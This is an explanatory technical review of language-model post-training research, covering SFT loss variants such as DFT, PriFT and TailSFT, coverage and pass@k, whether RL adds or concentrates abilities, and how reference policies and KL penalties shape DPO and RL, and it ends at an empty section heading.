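PriFT calculates its token weights from a frozen copy of the model as it was before SFT, so training can't change them. PriFT-prob uses the frozen model's probability for each token as the weight. This still favours easy tokens, such as function words, over the ones that matter for the reasoning. PriFT-mass instead keeps or drops each token. It adds up the frozen model's probabilities for the demonstration token and every token that is no more likely, and keeps the demonstration token if the total is at least 0.5. For example, if four candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the second would be kept because its total is 0.6, and the third would be dropped because its total is 0.3.

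The researchers fine-tuned models on 100,000 mathematics examples with each loss and then applied the same RL, using a variant of GRPO. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| SFT loss | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | pass@16 before RL | pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.22 | 42.67 | 55.03 | 70.24 |
| DFT | 36.36 | 39.63 | 57.41 | 59.40 |
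| PriFT-prob | 36.65 | 46.23 | 63.77 | 70.16 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.21 | 47.65 | 65.58 | 67.58 |

DFT scored 13 points higher than ordinary SFT before RL and 3 points lower after it. DFT was also slightly ahead on pass@16 before RL, so that measure would not have predicted the reversal. Pass@k with a larger $k$ might have. On a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT's pass@k levelled off sooner than the other methods' as the number of samples grew, and the DFT model assigned many tokens a probability close to 1.

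Accuracy did not reverse on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. DFT still led ordinary SFT after RL, although its lead fell from about 13.6 points to 3 and its pass@16 was lower than ordinary SFT's.

The PriFT models had the best accuracy both before and after RL, so a high SFT score does not necessarily hurt later results. DFT and PriFT-prob use the same formula and had nearly the same SFT score on Qwen3-8B-Base, but their scores differed by 6.6 points after RL. The two methods differ only in which copy of the model supplies the weights.

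Ordinary SFT is a weak baseline here, because it lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy from 29.87% to 23.22%. The researchers don't report results for RL run directly on the base model, so we can't tell how much of the final accuracy depends on SFT. They also don't compare PriFT with PEAR, whose weights also depend on the model being trained and which might have the same feedback problem.

The two remedies appear to conflict, because AESL gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well, while PriFT-prob gives more weight to tokens that the original model predicted well. Both could still keep the model from narrowing. AESL stops raising a token's probability once it is high, and PriFT avoids forcing the model to learn tokens that were improbable under the original model. Nobody has yet compared the two methods with the same data and RL.

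### What "stronger" has to mean

An SFT model with a higher average score on single attempts does not always give a better result after RL. It did for the AceReason models, whose scores rose because they trained on more problems and more solutions to each problem. The benefit did not carry over to RL when scores rose through many passes over the same data, easy examples, or a loss that reinforced outputs that were already likely. Of these changes, only adding problems and solutions gives the model more ways to solve more problems.

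The claim holds only if "stronger" means that the SFT model solves more problems, including hard ones, when allowed many attempts, and still gives reasonable probability to good solutions it hasn't memorised. Pass@64 and held-out loss measure these two properties better than the SFT score does. These measures are still imperfect, as the reversals with TopLogP and DFT show, so a developer choosing between SFT losses would still need to run RL on models trained with more than one of them.

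This definition comes from experiments with verifiable rewards. It may matter less in RLHF, where graded scores let a policy improve without relying on rare successes. The AceReason team and Kang and colleagues also used no KL penalty. Adding one could make a narrow SFT model a greater handicap.

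## TailSFT: training the SFT model for coverage

Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 predicted the result of RL better than the SFT score, so an obvious next step is to design SFT to raise pass@k. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) does this by skipping the examples on which the model has already improved most. The method often helps, though probably by less than the headline figures suggest. The case for it also assumes that RL mainly strengthens responses the model can already produce, which is disputed.

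Nearly all the rewards in the experiments below came from automatic checks, and in one experiment a language model gave partial credit for intermediate steps. None of the rewards came from human preferences.

### The coverage profile

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives coverage an exact definition. Write $\pi_D$ for the distribution that the demonstrations come from, $\mu$ for the distribution of prompts and $\pi$ for the model. The coverage profile at scale $N$ is

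$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of demonstration probability that the model underweights by a factor of $N$ or more. Despite the name, smaller values mean better coverage.

The scale $N$ corresponds roughly to a sampling budget. If the demonstrator always gives the same response and the model gives it probability $1/N$, the model needs around $N$ attempts to produce it. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. When the reward is pass or fail, the average score from best-of-N is pass@N. The coverage profile usually can't be calculated because $\pi_D$ is unknown, so Malladi and colleagues measure pass@16 instead.

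Lowering the average SFT loss, or cross-entropy, also lowers the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model, which is the average of $\log(\pi_D/\pi)$ over the demonstrations. The coverage profile measures how often this log-ratio is very large, so the average can improve while the model badly underweights more of the demonstrations. When Chen and colleagues trained models to find paths through graphs, the KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse.

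### Eight paths through a graph

Malladi and colleagues used a similar task to test their idea on a small GPT-2-style model. Each prompt lists the connections in a graph with ten layers, and the model must write a path from the first layer to the last. Three layers each have two usable nodes, so every graph has 2³ = 8 valid paths. The model sees a random valid path for each graph in pretraining, but in SFT only one path per graph is correct. The graphs are split into a larger and a smaller group, and the correct path follows a different rule in each. A graph's group depends on a calculation on the node numbers that is very hard to learn.

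Cross-entropy can improve while coverage worsens. As an invented example, suppose the larger group contains three-quarters of the graphs. The model can't tell the groups apart, so it splits its probability the same way on every graph between the path that would be correct for the larger group and the one that would be correct for the smaller group.

| | Pretrained | Ordinary SFT | Filtered SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
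| Probability of the larger group's path | 0.125 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Probability of the smaller group's path | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 2.08 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Coverage profile at N = 16 (lower is better) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| pass@1 | 12.5% | 73% | 34% |
| pass@16 | 88% | 82% | 99.8% |

Ordinary SFT halves the cross-entropy, but the model underweights the smaller group's path by a factor of 50. As a result, the coverage profile rises to 0.25 and pass@16 falls below its starting value. The filtered model has a slightly higher cross-entropy and a much lower pass@1, but it solves nearly every graph within 16 attempts.

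Cross-entropy and coverage don't have to conflict. In this example, a model that gave the two paths probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 would have the lowest possible cross-entropy, about 0.56, and a pass@16 above 99%. This fits Chen and colleagues' main theorem, that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage provided the model can represent the demonstrations' distribution. Cross-entropy is a poor guide to coverage when training stops before reaching that minimum.

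In the real experiment, ordinary SFT gave the lowest cross-entropy and the highest pass@1, while all three filtering methods gave a much higher pass@8. Two of the filters used only the current loss. One skipped examples whose loss was below a fixed threshold, and the other skipped the lowest-loss fraction of each batch. TailSFT, which compares each example's current loss with its initial loss, did slightly worse than both. Malladi and colleagues explain that a perfectly pretrained model would start with the same loss of log 8 on every graph, so the initial loss adds only noise here.

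### How TailSFT works

TailSFT changes which examples contribute to each update:

1. Before training, run the starting model on every demonstration and record its average loss per response token.
2. At each training step, calculate the current loss on every example in the batch and subtract the recorded initial loss.
3. Skip a set fraction of the batch, choosing the examples whose loss has fallen most.
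4. Update the model on the remaining examples with the ordinary SFT loss.

If the fraction skipped is a quarter and the batch has eight examples, the update uses six. A skipped example stays in the dataset, so the model can still train on it later. The fraction can stay fixed or rise during training, for example from zero to a half. The main extra computation is the initial pass over the data.

TailSFT chooses which examples to skip by how far their loss has fallen during training. It skips an example whose loss has fallen from 2.0 to 1.2 before one whose loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the first still has the higher loss. This is meant to preserve the starting model's relative probabilities for correct responses. Suppose that model gives solution A a probability of 0.15, solution B 0.05 and wrong answers 0.80. If training stopped on each solution once its probability had quadrupled,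 A would reach 0.60 and B 0.20, which keeps the ratio at three to one. With a fixed threshold of 0.40, both would end at 0.40.

Malladi and colleagues prove that, with the best choice of threshold, stopping relative to the starting model gives coverage at least as good as ordinary SFT or any fixed threshold. Their proof assumes that the ideal policy is the starting model with every unrewarded response removed and the rest scaled up equally. That policy is also the limit of the KL-penalised optimum for a pass-or-fail reward as β approaches zero. The proof leaves out prompts, and it covers a threshold on each response rather than the fraction per batch that TailSFT uses. It therefore supports TailSFT's design but does not guarantee that TailSFT achieves the same coverage.

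### Results on OLMo 3 7B

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned the OLMo 3 7B base model on one mathematics dataset and, separately, on three code datasets. TailSFT had a higher pass@16 than ordinary SFT in 15 of the 18 pairs of dataset and benchmark they tested, with gains of up to 16.8 points on code and 3.1 on mathematics. The changes in pass@1 were mixed.

The table gives pass@16 for some of the pairs, including the three where TailSFT did not help. In CruxEval-O, the model must predict a program's output, and in CruxEval-I, it must find an input that would produce a given output.

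| SFT data | Test | Base model | Ordinary SFT | TailSFT | Same learning rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | AIME 2022–2025 | 20.9 | 15.2 | 18.3 | Yes |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | OMEGA-500 (mathematics) | 26.1 | 32.8 | 32.6 | Yes |
| BigCode | CruxEval-O | 32.1 | 24.2 | 41.0 | No |
| BigCode | CruxEval-I | 70.5 | 61.7 | 65.8 | No |
| OpenCodeInstruct | CruxEval-O | 32.1 | 40.1 | 44.5 | Yes |
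| OpenCodeInstruct | HumanEval+ (programming) | 79.3 | 86.0 | 83.2 | Yes |
| OpenCodeInstruct | LiveCodeBench | 32.3 | 34.6 | 33.5 | Yes |

Part of TailSFT's benefit is that it does less damage than ordinary SFT. On AIME and on CruxEval-I after BigCode training, ordinary SFT lowered pass@16 below the base model's, and TailSFT recovered only some of the loss.

The last column matters because the largest gains come from comparisons in which the learning rate also differed. For BigCode and for Magicoder, another code dataset, the main results compare ordinary SFT at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ with TailSFT at 2 × 10⁻⁵, so TailSFT also made smaller updates. On MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, using the same rate for both methods cuts TailSFT's gain after BigCode training from 4.1 points to 2.1. There is no ordinary SFT run at the lower rate for CruxEval-O, so we can't tell how much of the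 16.8-point gain comes from skipping examples.

Lowering the learning rate may be a simpler way to get the same benefit. Ordinary SFT at 1 × 10⁻⁵ had a pass@16 on MBPP+ of 79.5 with BigCode and 80.7 with Magicoder, higher than TailSFT's 78.8 and 78.7 in the main results. But its pass@1 was lower, by about four points with BigCode and 1.5 with Magicoder.

The mathematics and OpenCodeInstruct experiments used the same rate for both methods. These experiments account for eight of the 18 pairs, including all three failures. TailSFT gained about 1 to 4 points in the other five of those eight pairs.

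To predict where TailSFT will help, Malladi and colleagues look at problems that the base model sometimes, but not nearly always, solves within 16 attempts. They estimate how much ordinary SFT lowers pass@16 on some of these problems and raises it on others. The losses were larger than the gains in 11 of the 18 pairs. TailSFT raised pass@16 on these problems in ten of those pairs and left it essentially unchanged in the other. For OpenCodeInstruct and HumanEval+, the losses were only 0.23 times the gains, and TailSFT did worse. The test needs only one ordinary SFT run, but they evaluated it on the same experiments that led them to develop it.

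### Results after GRPO

Malladi and colleagues then ran GRPO from both kinds of SFT model, with four rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The table gives pass@1.

| SFT data | Test | Before GRPO: ordinary SFT | Before GRPO: TailSFT | After GRPO: ordinary SFT | After GRPO: TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | MATH-500, hardest level | 24.8 | 25.2 | 57.7 | 60.3 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
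| BigCode | MBPP+ | 53.0 | 51.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 |
| Magicoder | MBPP+ | 55.4 | 54.6 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | MBPP+ | 58.3 | 55.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |

The TailSFT models finished ahead in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. The OpenCodeInstruct result is the most convincing because both models were trained at the same learning rate, and TailSFT went from 2.4 points behind before GRPO to 1.6 ahead after it. The 3.9-point lead came on BigCode, where the learning rates differed. The main results don't include GRPO from an ordinary SFT model trained at the lowest rate, which would show whether TailSFT is better than making smaller updates.

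The experiments ran GRPO only on models whose TailSFT version had the higher pass@16 on the same test. They therefore don't test whether TailSFT would hurt the final result where it lowered coverage, as it did on HumanEval+ after training on OpenCodeInstruct.

### Changing the starting probability directly

The case for TailSFT assumes that RL can reinforce a good response only if the model samples it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by using SFT to change the probability of a single response, a line about life being like a box of chocolates. They raised its probability by fine-tuning models on a mixture of the line and other film quotes. They also trained models to make the line less likely.

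They then ran RL with a sparse reward, given only when the response contained the exact line. The table shows the model's probability of producing the line before and after RL.

| Model | Raised by SFT | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% |

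Every model in which SFT had lowered the probability of the line stayed at 0%. The largest unmodified model also learned nothing because it never produced the line, so model size did not make up for missing coverage.

Clay and colleagues tried a denser reward, which scored responses by how few edits would turn them into the target. This helped the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B, which reached nearly 50%. But the model that had already learned the line from SFT did worse than with the sparse reward, probably because near misses now earned almost as much as the exact words.

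The researchers repeated the test with one AIME problem, which is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The dense reward came from a language model that gave partial credit for reaching any of five key steps.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before RL | After RL, sparse reward | After RL, dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability raised by SFT | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
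| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Probability lowered by SFT | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the dense reward, the unmodified model overtook the SFT-trained model. Clay and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards, rather than RL itself, prevent models from going beyond the starting model's abilities. Their evidence is thin for such a broad claim, since it covers one quotation and one problem, and the starting model already solved the problem about once in 26 attempts. The judge also had the solution steps, so the reward carried much of the information that a demonstration would.

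The outcome of training doesn't depend only on the starting probability. With a sparse reward, Qwen2-7B learned the quotation almost perfectly from a starting probability of 3.5%, while a starting probability of 3.9% on the AIME problem led to only 10.2% after training.

A reward model also gives graded scores, so these results support the idea that RLHF depends less than RLVR on rare successes. But the dense rewards here were designed to be accurate for a known answer, and a learned reward model isn't guaranteed to be accurate. Even with partial credit, the model that SFT had made less likely to solve the AIME problem never reached the answer, although its average reward rose to about 0.6 as it learned intermediate steps.

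### Does RL add abilities or concentrate existing ones?

If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the SFT model limits what RL can achieve. The best-known evidence for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarises the result: models trained with RL did much better than their base models on the first attempt, but the advantage often disappeared when both had many attempts. This would mean that RL reduces the number of attempts needed to solve a problem but doesn't make new problems solvable.

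*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) says that *ProRL* (2025) found the opposite, that longer RL runs can broaden coverage. Qu also cites a study in which models learned two functions separately and then learned to combine them through RL, although they had never trained on the combination.

Cheng and colleagues tested both possibilities. They ran 200 steps of GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base and from the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT. They also trained a version of Qwen with 5,000 coding problems added. They sampled 1,024 responses to every test question before and after RL.

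| Test | Model | RL problems | pass@1 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | Mathematics | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | Mathematics | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | Mathematics | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | Qwen | Mathematics | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
| CodeContests (programming) | Qwen | Mathematics and code | 19.7 → 31.6 | 63.1 → 60.5 |
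| BoxNet (planning) | Qwen | Mathematics | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| BoxNet (planning) | Gemma | Mathematics | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But coverage grew clearly on BoxNet, where the models have to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. Gemma's pass@1 fell as its coverage rose, because it solved more of the problems but became less reliable on those it could already solve.

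Some of the other changes are too small to interpret. Qwen's fall on AIME 2024 came from two questions. Before RL, it solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, and afterwards it solved neither. Its rise on AIME 2025 also came from two questions, and statistical tests can't distinguish either change from chance. On CodeContests, adding code to the training lost 22 questions and gained 12. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. BoxNet is stronger evidence because Gemma solved 14 of the 100 problems for the first time and lost none.

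A high pass@1024 can also reflect luck. Qwen's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 100% to 97.5% after RL on mathematics, but the questions are multiple choice, so a model that guesses at random should get nearly all of them right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues report that another study found that checking the reasoning as well as the answer can change these comparisons.

Success rates on individual questions changed in both directions. One CodeContests question requires summing the differences between all pairs in a long list. Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts before RL on mathematics and code, but in none afterwards, because every program it wrote was too slow. Gemma went from 0 to 749 successes on one BoxNet problem.

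Even the BoxNet result doesn't prove that RL created a new ability, because a model with no successes in 1,024 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 0.3%. Cheng and colleagues argue that RL can broaden coverage just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has. If a problem's success rate rises from 0.01% to 1%, its pass@1024 rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. RL can also reduce coverage by making a necessary strategy rarer.

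They also compared strategies directly by having a language model classify Qwen's responses to 240 questions, with 16 responses per question before and after RL on mathematics. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the responses after RL used a strategy that did not appear in the 16 responses from before RL. Some of these strategies may be new, but 16 samples are too few to show that the original model never used them.

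### When RL can combine separate skills

Qu argues that the answer depends on what the starting model can do, and that a model can know each step of a solution without being able to produce the whole. To test this, Qu trained three small models on two operations. One moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in turn to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451.

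After SFT on each operation separately, all three models could do both almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. GRPO then left both Qwen models at zero, while Gemma-3-1B reached a pass@1 of 47.6%. According to the training logs, this was because Gemma had already solved six of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before RL.

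A few worked combinations in the SFT data made a large difference to Qwen3-1.7B:

| Combined examples in SFT | pass@1 before and after RL | pass@64 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

After SFT on 100 examples, RL greatly increased coverage, the number of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts. After SFT on 300, the model could already solve most of them, so RL mainly made it more reliable. These are small models on an artificial task, but the results suggest that a few demonstrations of complete solutions can help RL more than further training on the separate steps. Gemma's improvement also shows that RL can succeed even when a model scores zero on a held-out test, if it can solve at least a few of the training prompts.

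## Choosing, resetting and removing the reference policy

The TailSFT experiments used GRPO without a KL penalty, so the SFT model mattered only as a starting policy. To find out what the reference policy contributes, researchers have to vary it while keeping the starting policy fixed. DPO makes this easy because the reference enters the loss only through the probabilities it gives to the two responses in each pair. Any model whose probabilities are available can be the reference, even one too large to train. The DPO experiments below used preferences from language models rather than people, mostly GPT-4's scores in the UltraFeedback dataset.

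### A different reference for the same starting model

In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on two 7-billion-parameter SFT models. They compared the usual reference, the SFT model itself, with a much more capable 70-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO. The table gives average scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Reference policy | Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B |
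|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 65.84 | 66.10 |
| The SFT model itself | 68.87 | 68.41 |
| SOLAR-0-70B | 67.86 | 68.90 |
| Intel-7B-DPO, already aligned | 70.13 | 69.72 |

The aligned 7B reference, a model from Intel, gave the best result for both models. The 70B reference was a point worse than the SFT model in one case and half a point better in the other. Kim and colleagues conclude that a reference's earlier alignment matters more than its general ability. But the Intel model was the same size as the models in training, so similarity could explain part of its advantage. The benchmarks only test which of several fixed answers a model finds most probable, so they are weak evidence of how well it writes.

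In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) replaced the SFT reference with more capable models. Performance improved only when the new reference was compatible with the model being trained. They think compatibility comes from a shared architecture or shared pretraining data. The two models don't need to share a tokenizer.

The DPO loss suggests why an unrelated reference might fail. Write $\gamma$ for a model's log-ratio between the two responses in a pair, $\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$. The strength with which a pair changes the policy is proportional to

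$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\gamma_{\text{ref}} - \gamma_\theta]\big)$$

When DPO starts from its own reference, this strength is 0.5 for every pair. With a different reference, it varies between pairs from the start. At β = 0.1, it is 0.95 if the reference's $\gamma$ is 30 nats higher than the starting model's, and 0.05 if it is 30 nats lower. If the two models produce similarly worded text, these gaps may mostly reflect which responses the reference has learned to prefer. If their wording differs, the gaps may mostly reflect that difference, in which case DPO concentrates on an arbitrary selection of pairs. Neither paper tests this explanation.

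A reference model that has already trained on the same preference data causes a different problem. Kim and colleagues measured the average $\gamma$ on UltraFeedback for three versions of SOLAR 10.7B. It was −38.6 for the SFT model, −25.1 after DPO on another dataset, and 84.4 after DPO on UltraFeedback. They attribute the last value to overfitting. If a developer used that last model as the reference for training the SFT model at β = 0.1, the gradient from an average pair would stay at nearly full strength until the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one had risen by a factor of about $e^{100}$. Developers who download an aligned model as a reference often can't tell which preference data it was trained on.

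### How tightly to hold the policy

Liu and colleagues also varied β. They used DPO to train two SFT models, one based on Mistral 7B and the other on Llama 2 7B, on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with each original SFT model as the reference for its own run. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2 and are corrected for GPT-4's preference for long responses. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

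| β | Win rate, Mistral | Win rate, Tülu 2 | Ranking accuracy, Mistral | Ranking accuracy, Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output | 70.4% | 68.0% |

The developers of both SFT models had used β = 0.1 in their own DPO runs. The best values here were five to ten times smaller, but halving β from its best value erased all of the Tülu model's gains, and halving it again made the output unusable.

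A lower β lets the policy reverse more of the reference's rankings. It also lets the probabilities of a small share of tokens change drastically, which Liu and colleagues think makes the model unstable. The last row shows both effects. Its ranking accuracy is the highest but its writing is poor or unusable, so a policy can become very good at distinguishing the two responses in a pair while becoming worse at producing either.

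### Why the lowest validation loss can mislead

Before DPO, both SFT models ranked the pairs correctly less than half the time. Length probably explains some of this, since GPT-4 tends to prefer longer responses, which tend to have lower probabilities.

Other reference models have the same problem. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tested ten, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, and found that they rarely ranked the responses in common preference datasets well, even though many had probably trained on the preferred responses.

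SFT does not train a model to rank responses. Suppose a model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.03, and SFT on similar text raises these to 0.04 and 0.12. The loss on the preferred response has fallen by 1.39, but the rejected response is still three times as likely.

Developers commonly take the SFT checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and use it as both the starting policy and the reference. In *Select Before Use*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this often fails, and that the choice of checkpoint substantially affects the final model. They attribute the failure to a conflict between imitation, which SFT rewards, and telling good responses from bad, which preference training needs.

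Their alternative, RewardRank, estimates how much a checkpoint already agrees with the preference objective. It requires no extra training, so a developer can score every saved checkpoint before choosing one. On the recipe for Zephyr, a well-known open chat model, the selected checkpoint raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% relative to the baselines, which would be equivalent to a rise from 10% to about 16.8%. Because each checkpoint was both the starting policy and the reference, the result doesn't show which role made the difference.

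This appears to contradict Kang and colleagues, who found that a low held-out loss predicted better results after RL. Their RL used a checker and no KL penalty, so the SFT models only had to sample correct solutions. Preference training also depends on how the model orders two plausible responses, which the loss on demonstrations doesn't measure. A developer preparing for RLVR and one preparing for DPO could therefore reasonably choose different checkpoints from the same SFT run.

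### Desired behaviours that the reference rarely shows

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that a reference should be judged by its recall, meaning how much good behaviour it still covers. Their argument concerns small models distilled from larger ones. Developers often run preference training on the distilled model because it is cheaper, but distillation tends to keep a model's common behaviours and drop its rare ones.

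Cha and Cho describe two traps. In the sampling trap, the policy stays close to a reference that rarely shows the desired behaviour, so the behaviour never appears among the responses that receive rewards. In the learning trap, the behaviour does appear, but the penalty for adopting it outweighs the reward.

For RL with a KL penalty, sampling is usually a harder limit to overcome than the penalty itself. The penalty grows only logarithmically as the reference's probability for a response falls, so at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, always writing a response with a reference probability of $10^{-30}$ would add a penalty of only about 1.4. A good reward could outweigh that, but the policy would never sample the response to receive it.

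DPO has no sampling problem during training, because the pairs are fixed, but Cha and Cho say its gradient vanishes on pairs whose preferred response is rare under the reference. If training begins from the reference, every pair starts with a strength of 0.5, so the gradient vanishes only later. Suppose the reference makes the preferred response 100,000 times less likely than the rejected one. By the time the policy has made the two equally likely, the pair's strength has fallen to 0.24 at β = 0.1, and to 0.003 at β = 0.5. With a large β, DPO therefore almost stops correcting the ranking before the policy favours the preferred response.

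Cha and Cho first tested the argument on points drawn from eight clusters instead of text. One model covered six of the clusters, its distilled version covered only three or four, and an exact reward favoured a single target cluster. They ran PPO, GRPO and DPO with 20 random seeds, and starting from the distilled model consistently gave worse results. They report the same pattern for SmolLM2, a family of small language models, where aligning the larger model before distilling it gave higher rewards and less variation between runs.

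The experiments change the starting policy and the reference together, so we can't tell from them how much of the harm comes from the KL penalty. The title's "must" is also too strong, because AceReason-Nemotron 1.0 improved greatly when RL started from a distilled model, though that RL used a checker and no KL penalty. Distillation hurts later RL only if it removes something the reward is meant to encourage.

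### Replacing the reference during training

Developers can replace the initial reference policy during training. In a reference reset, they freeze a copy of the current policy, compute the KL penalty against that copy for a while, and then repeat the process.

If every round reached its optimum, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(t\, r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

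where $\pi_0$ is the original reference. Ten rounds at β = 1 would therefore end at the same policy as a single round at β = 0.1. Resets don't make a better final policy possible in principle. They let the policy travel as far as a weak penalty would allow, in steps that a strong penalty keeps small.

*sDPO* applies this idea to DPO. Kim and colleagues ran DPO on about 12,000 easier pairs, then used the resulting model as both starting policy and reference for about 60,000 harder ones. The average benchmark score was 74.31, compared with 72.67 for ordinary DPO on all the pairs at once. When they split the same pairs at random, the two-step method scored 72.56, so the reset alone didn't help and much of the gain must depend on the order of the data. *Pre-DPO* (2025) uses a policy already improved by preference training as a guiding reference, and reports further gains without outside models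 or extra data.

In RL, developers usually reset the reference because a fixed one eventually hinders training. ProRL, which studied longer RL runs, found that the KL penalty could come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's progress, so it replaced the reference periodically. DeepSeek did the same for R1. In the earlier DeepSeekMath, it replaced the reference each time it retrained the reward model.

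### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give another reason for resets. They prove that RL with a fixed reference can make the best response extremely rare, even when the starting model produces it quite often and the average reward keeps rising during training. They call this coverage collapse.

Their demonstration has one prompt and 102 possible responses. The best response earns a reward of 1 and has a starting probability of 6.25%. A runner-up earns 0.8 and has a probability of 33.3%. The other 100 responses earn nothing and share the rest. The policy stores one score, or logit, for each response, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. On the first step, each logit changes by

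$$\alpha\, \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward, which starts at 0.329. With $\alpha = 1$, the best response's logit rises by 0.042. The runner-up's rises by 0.157, because it is over five times as likely and still well above average. After this step the average reward has risen to 0.356, but the probability of the best response has fallen from 6.25% to 6.16%. The KL penalty makes no difference yet, because the policy and the reference begin as the same model.

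As the runner-up becomes more common, its logit rises faster, which makes it more common still and the best response rarer. Once the runner-up dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8 and only the best response scores clearly above that. But if the best response's probability has fallen to 0.001 by then, its logit rises by only about 0.0002 per step. The reward curve levels off, and training appears to have finished.

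The theorem concerns a harsher version of this example, under the following assumptions:

- There is one prompt, and every response has its own logit, so training on one response doesn't spill over to similar ones.
- The algorithm is REINFORCE, the basic method from which PPO and GRPO descend, with exact gradients instead of estimates from samples.
- The learning rate is fixed and no higher than 0.2. The KL penalty can have any strength, or be absent, and is always measured from the starting policy.
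- For a chosen accuracy ε of at most 1/64, the best response earns 1, the runner-up earns 1 − 3ε, and at least 1/ε other responses earn nothing.
- The starting probabilities are 1/6 for the best response, 1/3 for the runner-up and 1/2 for all the others together.

Coverage here means the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, which starts at 6. Huang and colleagues prove that this number must exceed $\frac{1}{7}e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$ at some point before the policy can come within ε of the maximum reward and stay there. The average reward rises the whole time coverage is worsening.

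With ε = 0.001, the second-best response has a reward of 0.997 and there are 1,000 worthless responses. The probability of the best response must fall from 1 in 6 to less than 1 in 387 before it recovers. Drawing a few dozen responses from the starting policy and keeping the one with the highest reward would almost certainly have found the best response.

A KL penalty measured from the starting policy can't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to end up near the maximum. The starting policy makes the runner-up twice as likely as the best response. To come within 0.001 of the maximum, the final policy must make the best response at least twice as likely as the runner-up. By the reweighting formula, this requires $e^{0.003/\beta}$ to be at least 4, so β can't exceed about 0.002. A penalty that weak doesn't pull the policy back until most of the coverage is gone.

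### How far the theorem reaches

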